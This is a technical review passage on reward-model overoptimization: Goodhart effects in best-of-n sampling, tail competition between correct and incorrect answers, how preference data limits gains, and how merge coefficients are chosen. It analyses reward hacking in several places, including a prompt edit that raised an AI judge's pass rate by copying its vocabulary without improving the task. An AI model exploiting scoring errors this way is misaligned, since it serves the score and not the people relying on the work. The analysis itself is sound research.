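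*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that as the proxy-reward threshold for selecting answers rises, the average gold reward of the selected answers can approach the average over all answers, even though their proxy reward grows without limit. This happens when the error is independent of gold reward and heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense), and very high gold rewards are sufficiently rarer than very large errors. If the error is still independent but its tail is lighter than any exponential, and gold reward has no upper limit, the average gold reward of the selected answers also grows without limit.

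Suppose a reward model scores answers perfectly, except that one answer in 1,000 gets an enormous bonus regardless of its quality. The bonuses vary so much in size that the answer with the largest one always wins. Best-of-n then returns the best sampled answer if none has a bonus, and an answer of average quality otherwise. If gold reward has a standard deviation of 1, the average gain is 1.74 at n = 16 and 2.27 at n = 100, but it drops to 1.19 at n = 1,000 and 0.02 at n = 5,000.

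Independent errors can therefore cancel the whole benefit of selection, but they cannot make the result worse than average. If the error is fixed at some value z, requiring a score above t means requiring a gold reward above t − z, which cannot lower the average gold reward. This holds for every z, so it holds overall. Best-of-n gives more weight to higher-ranked answers, which makes it equivalent to a mixture of such thresholds, so it cannot lower the average either. If gold reward falls below its starting level, the answers with the highest scores must be worse than average.

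Kwa and colleagues also proved that a KL penalty does not reliably prevent this failure in a trained model. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence close to zero, by very occasionally giving an answer with an extremely high score. Suppose that scores above a million have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ under the reference model. Raising that probability to one in 100,000 increases the average score by at least 10, but adds only about 0.0003 nats of KL divergence. Best-of-n would need an n of at least ten trillion to raise the probability that much, because it can raise an answer's probability at most n-fold.

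The researchers suggest using a bounded or light-tailed reward to prevent the problem in training. Squashing the scores into a fixed range would not help best-of-n, however, because the answers would stay in the same order.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined do not appear to have heavy tails. They scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores were roughly normal. So were the scores that a smaller reward model gave to 30,000 sequences of random tokens, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also used an optimizer to search for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence it found in 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average proxy reward by less than 0.03. The evidence covers only two reward models, and 16,000 samples are too few to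 learn much about rarer answers. A light-tailed score also doesn't strictly prove that the error is light-tailed, although the researchers consider any other explanation unlikely.

### Errors that depend on quality

If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, gold reward should not decline, yet Gao and colleagues measured a decline. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality, because the features that give an answer an undeservedly high score may also make it worse. They acknowledge other possibilities, including that OpenAI's reward models had heavier-tailed errors than the public ones they tested.

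Choosing the highest score can lower quality even if the reward model's errors average zero at every level of quality. Suppose a reward model scores good answers exactly, but gives an answer of quality −10 a score of either 100 or −120, with equal probability. Its average score for these bad answers is −10, which is correct. But if they are much more common than answers of quality 100, most answers that score 100 will have a quality of −10.

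Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, develop this idea for questions with a right answer. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose that both groups have normally distributed scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. The highest score in a large group of m answers is roughly

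μ + σ · √(2 ln m)

At small n, the highest-scoring answer usually comes from the group with the higher mean score. As n grows, the standard deviation matters more, and eventually the top answer comes from the group with the larger standard deviation, regardless of the means. So if correct answers score higher on average but incorrect answers have more variable scores, accuracy rises at first and then falls towards zero, even without heavy-tailed score distributions.

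Yano and colleagues estimate where the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one:

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

n* is only a rough estimate of where quality peaks, and it is very sensitive to the difference in spread between the scores of correct and incorrect answers. Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Then n* is about 7 if incorrect answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, about 260 if it is 1.3, and about 270,000 if it is 1.2. Two reward models with similar average accuracy could therefore have very different safe values of n.

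The formula for the normal distribution also gives the chance that an answer with a particular score is correct. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for incorrect ones. An answer that scores 1.8 then has a 69% chance of being correct, the highest chance at any score. An answer that scores 5 has only a 12% chance. The reward model is useful for most answers, but an answer with an extremely high score is probably wrong.

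Yano and colleagues report that simulations and real reward model scores are consistent with their analysis. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) found the decline on three standard benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school math), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and MATH (competition problems). At large n, the accuracy of best-of-n fell while the proxy reward was still rising. Correctness is the gold reward in these tests, so the decline cannot come from the quirks of a second reward model.

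### How many turning points?

Best-of-n uses only the order of the proxy scores, so its effect on gold reward depends on the average gold reward at each proxy percentile. As before, let u be the share of the reference model's answers that score lower than a given answer. Raising n slightly moves probability from answers below u = exp(−1/n), about the 94th percentile at n = 16, to answers above it. Gold reward falls when the answers that gain probability have a lower weighted average gold reward than those that lose it.

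Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem about the resulting curve. It makes three main assumptions:

- Strengthening the optimization always favors higher percentiles over lower ones.
- A small increase in strength changes each answer's probability by a proportion that rises smoothly with its percentile.
- Gold reward is bounded. The researchers consider this natural because people give ratings on finite scales.

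Best-of-n and exponential tilting both satisfy the first two. By the theorem, gold reward then either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. The paper distinguishes four cases, based on how gold reward changes with the proxy score at each end of the ranking.

| Case | Among the lowest-scoring answers, gold reward | Among the highest-scoring answers, gold reward |
|---|---|---|
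| Steady improvement | Rises with the score | Rises with the score |
| Reward hacking: a rise, then a fall | Rises with the score | Falls as the score rises |
| "Reward grokking": a fall, then a rise | Falls as the score rises | Rises with the score |
| Immediate decline | Falls as the score rises | Falls as the score rises |

Steady improvement is one of the four cases in this theorem, which the paper calls "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", so a decline does not always occur, even with an imperfect reward model. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simplest example: a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so best-of-n still picks the best answer.

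The theorem is also too broad as stated. Suppose that gold reward at percentile u is u − u²⁰ + u¹⁰⁰⁰, which meets all the conditions. It peaks at about 0.81 near the 85th percentile, falls to about 0.1 near the 99.5th, and then rises sharply to 1 at the 100th. Because the average of uᵏ under best-of-n is n/(n + k), the expected gold reward is 0.45 at n = 1, 0.64 at n = 5 and 0.24 at n = 140, after which it climbs towards 1. It therefore has two turning points. The proof uses a result about how often an average can change sign as n varies, but that result requires the averaged function to stay fixed, and in the proof that function changes with n.

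A narrower version holds for best-of-n. If gold reward rises and then falls as the percentile increases, the best-of-n curve has at most one turning point. This condition is plausible for many reward models, and it holds in Yano and colleagues' model when incorrect answers have the more variable scores, but a developer would have to check it for their own reward model. Two methods from the same paper, HedgeTune for choosing settings and a variant of best-of-n called Best-of-Poisson, are easiest to tune when the curve has only one peak.

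The table's middle column describes what happens as n approaches zero, but real sampling starts at n = 1. Suppose incorrect answers have a higher average score than correct ones, and their scores also vary more. The lowest scores then come almost entirely from incorrect answers, so the chance of being correct first rises with the score and later falls. This matches the reward hacking row, yet best-of-2 is already worse than taking a single answer. Best-of-2 improves on a single answer exactly when gold reward and proxy percentile are positively correlated over all the reference model's answers.

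### A worked example

Suppose that gold reward at percentile u is

u − 0.5u⁹

The second term is tiny for most answers, lowering gold reward by only 0.001 at the median. Gold reward rises with the proxy score up to about the 83rd percentile, where it is 0.74, and then falls to 0.5 at the top. The answers with the highest proxy scores are therefore about as good as those with median scores.

Using the same averages as before, best-of-n has an expected gold reward of

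n/(n + 1) − 0.5 · n/(n + 9)

| n | Average proxy percentile | Expected gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 67 | 0.576 |
| 6 | 86 | 0.657 |
| 16 | 94 | 0.621 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.531 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 0.503 |

Gold reward peaks at n = 6. By n = 100, about 60% of the improvement has been lost, and as n grows further, gold reward approaches 0.5. This is still above the starting level of 0.45, so best-of-n with this reward model is never worse than a single answer. If the coefficient were 0.8 instead of 0.5, gold reward would start at 0.42 and approach 0.2 as n grows.

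This reward model would do very well on an ordinary test, because it ranks about 93% of random pairs of answers correctly. The InstructGPT reward models, by comparison, predict human choices with roughly 70% accuracy. All of this model's mistakes involve at least one answer from about the top 17%. Random pairs include many easier comparisons, but best-of-n with a large n depends mainly on the comparisons the model gets wrong.

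Khalaf and colleagues built a similar defect into an experiment. They generated 60,000 answers to one summarization prompt and made the proxy agree with the gold reward except at the top of the ranking, where gold reward fell as the proxy rose. As expected, gold reward under best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased. Even when only the top 5% of answers had the defect, a carefully tuned, softer selection rule achieved about 10% more gold reward than best-of-n from an n of about 50 onward. At n = 50, best-of-n picks an answer from that top 5% 92% of the time. Because the researchers added the defect themselves, the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but not how common it is. They also saw gold reward rise and then fall in some runs without an added defect, using small proxies trained on a larger reward model's preferences.

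### Selection without gradients

These examples require only that a developer choose by a score whose errors are worst near the top, without gradients or changes to the language model's weights. Wahi argues that training, selection and prompt editing can all exploit the same scoring errors. If a reward model overrates long answers, training can make the language model wordier, best-of-n can pick its longest answers, and a prompt optimizer can add an instruction to elaborate. In one production system that Wahi describes, an automatic prompt edit raised an AI judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The rate rose because the edit adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system became no more precise at finding defects.

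Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling differ in which errors matter. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes two harmful kinds of error in reinforcement learning. If a bad answer scores higher than the best one, training can lead to reward hacking. If it scores above the model's current average but below the best answer, training can stall around it. The second kind of error matters much less for best-of-n with a large n. Best-of-16 returns an answer from the bottom half of the ranking only once in 65,536 prompts on average, so errors confined to that half have almost no effect.

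When a developer searches over merge coefficients, extrapolation strengths or temperatures, the candidates are settings instead of answers. The noise formula still applies if X is the true average quality of a setting and Z is the error in its average score. The developer will choose a worse setting than the starting one only if the reward model overrates the worse setting by more than the difference in quality. A bias shared by most prompts could cause such an error.

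The argument for a single turning point does not automatically apply to searches over temperatures or merge coefficients. It requires every increase in the setting to shift answers towards higher proxy scores. Increasing n in best-of-n always does this, but raising a temperature or moving a merge coefficient from 0 to 1 may raise the proxy reward at first and then lower it. The gold reward could have several peaks, so finding one by trying neighboring values would not rule out a better setting elsewhere.

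## How preference data limits useful optimization

A reward model's errors depend partly on how many comparisons it learned from, so a developer with more comparisons should be able to use a larger n before quality falls. Gao and colleagues tested this by varying the amount of training data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but α and β changed less regularly with the amount of data than with reward model size. The benefit came from new comparisons rather than longer training. Four passes through the same data gave the same gold score as one pass, while one pass through four times as much data did substantially better.

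Aouad and colleagues have since argued that the achievable gain in gold reward grows as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The gain therefore grows very slowly with M. Their experiments support slow growth, but the theory assumes a simpler setting than the one they tested.

### Choosing with limited information

The theory assumes a large collection of possible answers whose gold rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random share p of the answers is relevant. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt. The labels can be exact or contain noise that follows the Bradley-Terry model.

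The developer then uses the comparisons to choose a relevant answer. The reference model chooses without any information about the rewards, so its answers are worth μ on average. The gain is the expected gold reward of the developer's choice minus μ. Aouad and colleagues proved that, with exact or noisy labels,

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The proof consists of two short arguments, one for each quantity inside the minimum.

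The limit from K uses a general inequality. For any quantity f and any distributions P and Q, the average of f under P is at most KL(P‖Q) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under Q. Let P be the developer's choices, Q the reference model's choices, and f = t · (R − μ), where R is the gold reward of the chosen answer and t is any positive number. Under the reference model R is normal, so the average of exp(f) is exp(t²σ²/2). This gives

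gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This limit does not depend on comparisons or the training algorithm, so even a developer who knows every gold reward cannot exceed it. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved the same limit for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

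M limits the gain because M pairs contain at most 2M different answers. Since the rewards are independent, the labels give no information about any other answer, and choosing one gains nothing on average. The comparisons include at most about 2pM relevant answers, and the developer can at best find the best of these. The highest of k normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 ln k) on average, and a slightly more careful calculation gives the formula above.

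Aouad and colleagues construct a favorable case to show that a developer can get close to these limits. The developer compares every pair among about √(2M) answers, so M = 300,000 comparisons are enough to rank 774 answers completely. The developer then samples about exp(K) of the relevant ranked answers and returns the best one, which is a form of best-of-n. If the labels are noisy, ranking answers by the share of comparisons they won works almost as well once there are enough answers.

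If every answer is relevant, the best of 774 is about 3.2σ above average, while the upper limit for the same number of comparisons is 5.2σ. The researchers say the two bounds are within a factor of √2 of each other when K and M are large. That is correct if the relevant share p stays fixed, but the gap can be wider if p shrinks as the dataset grows.

### How far to optimize

The practical advice is to let K grow like ln(pM). With a smaller K, the developer misses some of the improvement that the data could support, and a larger K does not get past the limit set by the data.

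For best-of-n, the divergence is approximately ln n − 1, so if K grows like ln M, n grows in proportion to M. Ten times as many comparisons would justify 2.3 more nats of divergence, or ten times as many samples. If the favorable construction is a better guide than the upper limit, the divergence should increase by only half as much, and n should grow about threefold.

The advice covers how to adjust n but gives no starting value. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, setting K to the data limit in the upper bound gives an n of about 1.6 million, while using the favorable construction instead gives about 2,100. In practice nobody knows p, a stylized measure of how far data about one prompt helps with another. The advice is also less well tested than the formula for the gain, because Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the peak but not the K at which it occurs.

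### The experiment

The researchers used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold reward model. They generated 600 answers with the reference model, a small chat model called Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for each of 1,000 prompts that people had submitted to a chatbot comparison site. They then split the answers to each prompt into 300 separate pairs and used the gold model to label them, which gave 300,000 comparisons.

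They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on increasing amounts of this data, from 600 comparisons to all 300,000. For each setup, they fitted curves to ten proxies. They then measured best-of-n on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each and recorded the highest average gold gain at any n they tried. An n of 8,192 corresponds to 8.0 nats. If gold reward was still rising at n = 8,192, the recorded peak is the value at the end of the range.

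For a noisy version, they sampled each label using Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels. These changes mostly affect pairs with similar scores, unlike the uniform flips that Coste and colleagues used.

The table shows how well the formula a + b · √(ln M) fits the peak gains. R² is the share of the variation that the fitted curve explains.

| Proxy parameters | Labels | R² for best-of-n | R² for exponential tilting |
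|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | Exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | Exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The 97% to 99% range in the paper's abstract covers only the exact labels. With noisy labels, the fits are between 94.7% and 96.3%. The researchers suggest that averaging out noise takes more data, so the predicted pattern would be clearer in larger datasets.

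### What the fits can distinguish

The experiment rules out fast growth. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy trained on exact labels, a formula proportional to √(ln M) has an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. But ln M fits almost as well, at 0.990. With noisy labels, ln M fits this proxy slightly better than √(ln M), with R² values of 0.954 and 0.951 for best-of-n. The difference between these two formulas was not statistically significant in any of the four setups with this proxy, but √(ln M) fit significantly better for the two larger proxies trained on exact labels.

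The two formulas are hard to tell apart because they nearly coincide over this range. For ten proxies spaced evenly in √(ln M) between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a straight line in ln M would account for 99.8% of the variation in √(ln M). The researchers did not test other slow-growing formulas, such as a small power of M or a curve that levels off.

Increasing the data tenfold, from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons, raises √(ln M) by only 10.6%, from 3.21 to 3.55. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), doubling the gain achievable with 30,000 comparisons would take about 8 × 10¹⁷ comparisons.

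However, the percentages also depend on the constant a in the fitted curves. If the proxy trained on 600 comparisons gave no gain, the same tenfold increase, from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons, would raise the gain by 50%. For any value of a, this increase provides a third of the total improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Under the ln M formula it provides 37%, so a developer deciding whether to buy more labels would reach much the same conclusion with either formula.

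In this experiment, the datasets with more comparisons also had more prompts and allowed more training. The smallest covered two prompts and allowed one update to the proxy's weights, while the largest covered 1,000 prompts and allowed 500 updates. Gao and colleagues' earlier result suggests that extra updates alone contribute little, but it doesn't show how much the variety of prompts matters. A developer who collected ten times as many comparisons on the same prompts might gain less than this experiment suggests.

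The comparisons also all came from one process, so M could stand for the amount of information. That fails when datasets differ in quality. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that no single open preference dataset outperformed its own curated mixture, nor did a combination of almost all the popular ones. The choice of pairs can also matter. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on the best and worst answers from a pool improved the reward model.

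### A gap between the theory and the experiment

In the theory, comparisons give no information about an answer that does not appear in them. The experiment tested only new answers to new prompts, so the theory, taken literally, would predict no gain.

The training data also differed from the favorable construction. Each answer appeared in just one pair, so the proxy was never trained on a full ranking of any set of answers. With independent rewards and exact labels, every answer that won its only comparison has the same expected reward, 0.56σ above average. The developer would have no reason to prefer one winner to another, so extra data would never raise the gain above 0.56σ.

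The measured gains must therefore come from generalization, which the theory includes only by allowing one answer to be relevant to several prompts. A neural network learns which features good answers share and uses them to score new ones. Generalization can also let gains exceed the upper limit set by M. For instance, if quality depended only on whether an answer included an example, a few comparisons could reveal this, and further data would add almost nothing. The growth with √(ln M) is best treated as a pattern found in one family of models, since the theory makes it plausible but does not explain it.

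The rewards were not normally distributed either. For four prompts the researchers examined, the gold scores had a longer tail for bad answers than for good ones. This is a smaller problem, since the formula still fitted well.

### Best-of-n and exponential tilting

Aouad and colleagues repeated every measurement with exponential tilting to approximate ideal reinforcement learning. For each prompt, they weighted the 8,192 answers by exp(λ · r) and averaged the gold rewards.

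Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u by n · uⁿ⁻¹, or equivalently n · exp((n − 1) · ln u). It is therefore exponential tilting with ln u in place of the reward and n − 1 in place of λ. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proved that best-of-n and tilting by the reward itself give identical results only when the reward has a maximum and the amounts by which answers fall short of it follow an exponential distribution.

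For other reward distributions, the difference is often small. If rewards are normal, tilting shifts their mean by λσ² without changing their spread, at a KL divergence of λ²σ²/2. The gain is exactly σ√(2 · KL), the most any method can achieve at that divergence. The table compares this gain with that of best-of-n for σ = 1 and an error-free reward model.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-n gain | Tilting gain at the same divergence |
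|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.05 |

Best-of-n achieves between 91% and 95% of the maximum. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) also proved that the methods converge as answers get longer, for text whose tokens are independent of one another. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the result to text in which each token depends on the preceding ones. In both cases, n has to grow exponentially with the length of the answer. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token answer would need an n of about 22,000.

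*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) checked the relationship on real models. It estimated the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence for a summarization task and a safety task, using 10,000 reference answers per prompt. Best-of-n stayed on or near this limit throughout. PPO and GRPO, another widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, fell substantially below it at every divergence tested, even after an extensive search for good training settings. These comparisons use the reward that the methods were optimizing, so they measure efficiency, not overoptimization.

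The close agreement between the two columns of fits is unsurprising because both methods used the same proxies and pools of answers, and theory and experiment both suggest that they favor nearly the same answers. The tilting results show that the pattern does not depend on the exact selection rule, but they are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in practice. Unlike training, reweighting a pool cannot produce answers outside it or diverge from the pool's original, equal weights by more than ln 8,192, or 9.0 nats.

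### A plateau instead of a decline

Under the theory, gold reward rises with K and then levels off without ever falling, although the researchers warn that too large a K risks overoptimization. Their proxy scores each answer with its posterior mean, which is its expected gold reward given all the comparisons. The expected gold reward therefore equals the expected proxy reward for any way of choosing answers based on the comparisons. A larger K gives the developer more ways to raise the proxy reward, so it cannot lower the gold reward on average. In a particular case, the comparisons may still be misleading, and more optimization may then make the result worse.

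Too little preference data leaves a developer unable to tell the best answers apart, so further selection stops helping. Quality falls only if the reward model also gives some answers higher scores than the data justifies. Suppose that no answer in the training comparisons contains a table. A posterior mean would give answers with tables a cautious score, based on how good they are likely to be. An ordinary reward model has one set of weights, fitted to the comparisons, and gives these answers whatever score those weights happen to produce. If that score is too high, best-of-n sampling will choose answers with tables more often as n grows.

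Optimizing a score can lower true quality even if the score's errors average zero at every level of quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that the true result can become arbitrarily bad even if the errors also have the same small variance at every level. The developer is protected if, instead, answers with a given score are on average as good as the score indicates. A posterior mean meets this condition by definition, but *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, notes that such estimates often require too much computation. For a neural network, computing one would mean averaging over every set of weights that could plausibly explain the preference comparisons.

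The theory also assumes a mild worst case, in which a proxy with no information about quality picks answers that are average for the reference model. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a related model in which optimizing an uninformative objective does far more damage than acting at random. Most conceivable outcomes in their model are bad, and only a highly capable agent can reach them. Best-of-n is closer to the mild case, because it only selects among the reference model's answers.

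## Merge coefficients and the error from searching over settings

A developer who picks merge coefficients by reward score makes one choice, based on the average score over many prompts. Averaging cancels most of the random scoring error but not biases shared across prompts. The remaining effect of random error on the choice depends on the number of coefficients and prompts, and is simple to calculate.

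### Why averaging weights works

Averaging two unrelated networks usually gives a useless model. Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, leaves its behavior unchanged, so the twelfth unit in one network has no particular relation to the twelfth in another. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint avoid this problem, because each unit keeps roughly the role it had at the start. Such models also stay close together. The survey gives a bound on how far the loss of the averaged model (its error on the training objective) can exceed the mean loss of the original two:

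extra loss ≤ (L/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here L limits how sharply the loss can curve, and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. Halving the distance cuts the bound to a quarter.

Many merging methods work with task vectors. A task vector τ is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the base model it started from. The merged model is then

θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

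with one coefficient for each fine-tuned model. The coefficients don't have to add up to 1. In the main merge that Akiba and colleagues evolved from three models, they added up to nearly 2, so the search amplified the fine-tuning changes instead of merely averaging them.

### How developers choose coefficients

The simplest approach is a grid search, which scores every combination of a few values of each coefficient. It works for one or two coefficients, but ten values for each of eight coefficients would give 100 million combinations.

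Evolutionary search needs far fewer evaluations. *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them* (2024) gives pseudocode for CMA-ES, the algorithm that Akiba and colleagues also used:

1. Draw a batch of candidate settings from a normal distribution around a central setting.
2. Build and score the merged model for each candidate.
3. Move the center to a weighted average of the best candidates.
4. Adjust the width and shape of the distribution to favor directions that have been paying off, then repeat.

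Akiba and colleagues merged three models, tuning each model's weight and the share of its changes to keep. Their formula gives batches of nine candidates for these six numbers. The search ran for 1,000 trials, scored each one on 1,069 Japanese math problems, and kept the trial with the highest accuracy.

Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the scores collected so far. The model predicts the score of each untried setting, with a margin of uncertainty, and the algorithm next tries a setting that has a good chance of beating the current best. Some other methods tune the coefficients by gradient descent on an objective such as the confidence of the merged model's predictions. Using a reward score as the objective would amount to ordinary training with very few parameters.

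Two recent methods reduce the computation needed for each evaluation. In *αTransfer*, Huang, Tam and colleagues (2026) search on a small model and apply the resulting coefficients to a larger one from the same family. They sampled many combinations of coefficients and compared their rankings on the two models. The rank correlation was 0.90 between Qwen3 language models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and between 0.58 and 0.84 for pairs of vision models. Transferring coefficients made the search up to 20 times faster for language models. In the worst vision case, accuracy was 7 points lower than with a direct search on the large model, but still 7 points higher than with a plain average. In *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) reduces the computation for evolutionary merging by up to 50 times, using a statistical technique from educational testing to estimate each candidate's performance.

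### Merging models trained on reward models

In the examples so far, the score was accuracy on questions with known answers. Two studies by overlapping teams merged models trained by reinforcement learning against reward models, and also judged the merged models by reward.

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) address the fact that people want different things from a model. They train one copy of a language model against each of several reward models, then average the copies' weights. To suit a particular user, they sample random sets of averaging coefficients and keep the set that gives the highest value of that user's reward on validation examples. They can therefore change the balance between objectives without further training.

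The main language experiments used LLaMA-7b and PPO, with two reward models for each task. For news summaries, one reward model focused on completeness and the other on factual accuracy. As the merge coefficient moved from 0 to 1, both rewards stayed above the straight line between the two trained models, so a merge halfway between them kept more than half of each one's advantage. The merges also did nearly as well as training a separate model for every weighting of the two rewards, which takes much more compute.

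The researchers argue that this approach reduces the harm from a badly specified reward. They prove it for users whose true preferences are a weighted average of the proxy rewards, assuming no other model can beat the merges on one reward without losing on another. The proof does not cover flaws that all the reward models share. If every reward model overrates long answers, no weighting of them represents a user who prefers short ones. The language experiments scored merges only with the reward models used in training, so their curves show only proxy reward.

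Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, use weight averaging at three points:

- During reinforcement learning, the KL penalty pulls the model towards a moving average of its own recent weights, instead of towards the fixed reference model.
- After training, they merge two or more models trained on the same reward model, with the prompts in a different order for each.
- They then average the merged model with the starting point, and can use the result to start another round of training.

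The second step uses spherical interpolation, which preserves the length of the task vectors. If Ω is the angle between task vectors δ₁ and δ₂, the merged model is

θ_start + [sin((1 − λ)Ω)/sin Ω] · δ₁ + [sin(λΩ)/sin Ω] · δ₂

The task vectors in these experiments were nearly at right angles. At λ = 0.5, spherical interpolation therefore multiplies each one by 0.71, while an ordinary average multiplies it by 0.5. The merged model moves 41% further from the starting point in the same direction. This explains why spherical interpolation gave a higher proxy reward than ordinary averaging, at a slightly higher KL divergence, and it means that choosing a merging rule is also choosing how strongly to optimize.

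The third step has one coefficient, η:

θ = (1 − η) · θ_start + η · θ_merged

Ramé and colleagues found that as η decreases, the KL divergence falls proportionally faster than the proxy reward. A standard approximation helps to explain this. For a small change δ in the weights, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) sets out, the KL divergence is approximately

½ · δᵀFδ

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the model's outputs are to each direction of change. Multiplying δ by η multiplies this expression by η². The reward of a slightly changed model, however, moves roughly in proportion to η. Going halfway back to the starting point should therefore keep about half of the reward gain but only a quarter of the divergence. At η = 0.3, the value the researchers usually used to start a new round, the figures are 30% and 9%. The approximation becomes unreliable when training has changed the model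 a great deal.

The merged models achieved more proxy reward at a given KL divergence than any point along the training runs that produced them. This is limited evidence of quality, because in the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence without changing the gold reward. Ramé and colleagues could not check for the same problem with a larger gold model, because their proxy was already the largest reward model available. They acknowledge that the proxy tracks human preferences only near the reference model.

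The models were also compared side by side with outside models. Against Mixtral 8x7B, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, the models from five successive rounds scored 0.13, 0.16, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.17. These scores stopped improving after the third round, although the trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence improved in every round. Overoptimization would produce this pattern, but so would a model approaching the limit of what it can do. Every round also included more reinforcement learning, so the result is little evidence about merging in particular.

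### How much a search can gain from luck

A developer scores K settings on m prompts each and keeps the one with the highest average. The measured average for setting k is q_k + e_k, where q_k is the average over all the prompts it could be given and e_k is the error from using only m of them. If scores have standard deviation σ across prompts, e_k has standard deviation σ/√m.

The error of the winning setting cannot exceed the largest of the K errors. If the errors are normal, the largest is on average at most √(2 ln K) times their standard deviation, whether or not they are independent. Therefore

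average overestimate ≤ σ · √(2 ln K / m)

With 20 settings and 500 prompts, the limit is 0.11σ. If the settings are equally good and their errors are independent, the exact figure is 1.87σ/√500, or 0.08σ. Best-of-20 sampling has an error about 22 times larger. When the 20 answers are equally good and their scores differ only by random errors with standard deviation σ, the winning answer is overrated by an average of 1.87σ on each prompt.

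| Settings tried | Prompts per setting | Limit on the average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.06σ |
| 20 | 500 | 0.11σ |
| 20 | 50 | 0.35σ |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.12σ |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.24σ |

The number of prompts affects the limit much more than the number of settings does. Going from 20 settings to a million only about doubles the limit, while cutting the prompts from 500 to 50 more than triples it. A method that saves time by scoring each candidate on fewer examples therefore has to make up for the extra noise.

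The same limit applies to the quality lost by picking the wrong setting. The winner's measured average is at least as high as that of the truly best setting, so the loss in true quality is at most the winner's error minus the best setting's error. Which setting is truly best doesn't depend on the prompts the developer draws, so that setting's error averages zero. The average loss is therefore no larger than the average overestimate of the winner's quality.

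In practice the error is often even smaller. Developers usually score every setting on the same prompts, so a hard prompt lowers all the scores together without affecting which setting wins. Only variation across prompts in the differences between settings matters. Nearby settings, such as coefficients of 0.50 and 0.52, also produce similar models with similar errors, so searching over 20 of them introduces less error than searching over 20 unrelated models.

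Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a more general version:

average overestimate ≤ σ · √(2I / m)

I is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice and the measured scores. It measures how much the choice depends on the particular data. I is at most ln K, and equals ln K when the measured scores alone determine the choice and every setting is equally likely to win. If one setting is clearly better than the rest, it wins whichever prompts the developer draws, so I is close to zero and there is almost no overestimate.

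The general version implies that if the developer scores the chosen setting again on fresh prompts, the new score has no selection bias, because the choice is independent of the new errors. It also implies that the top few settings are less overrated on average than the single winner. For the best 5 of 20 settings on 500 prompts, the limit on the average overrating is 0.07σ, compared with 0.11σ for the single winner.

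### Searches that learn from earlier scores

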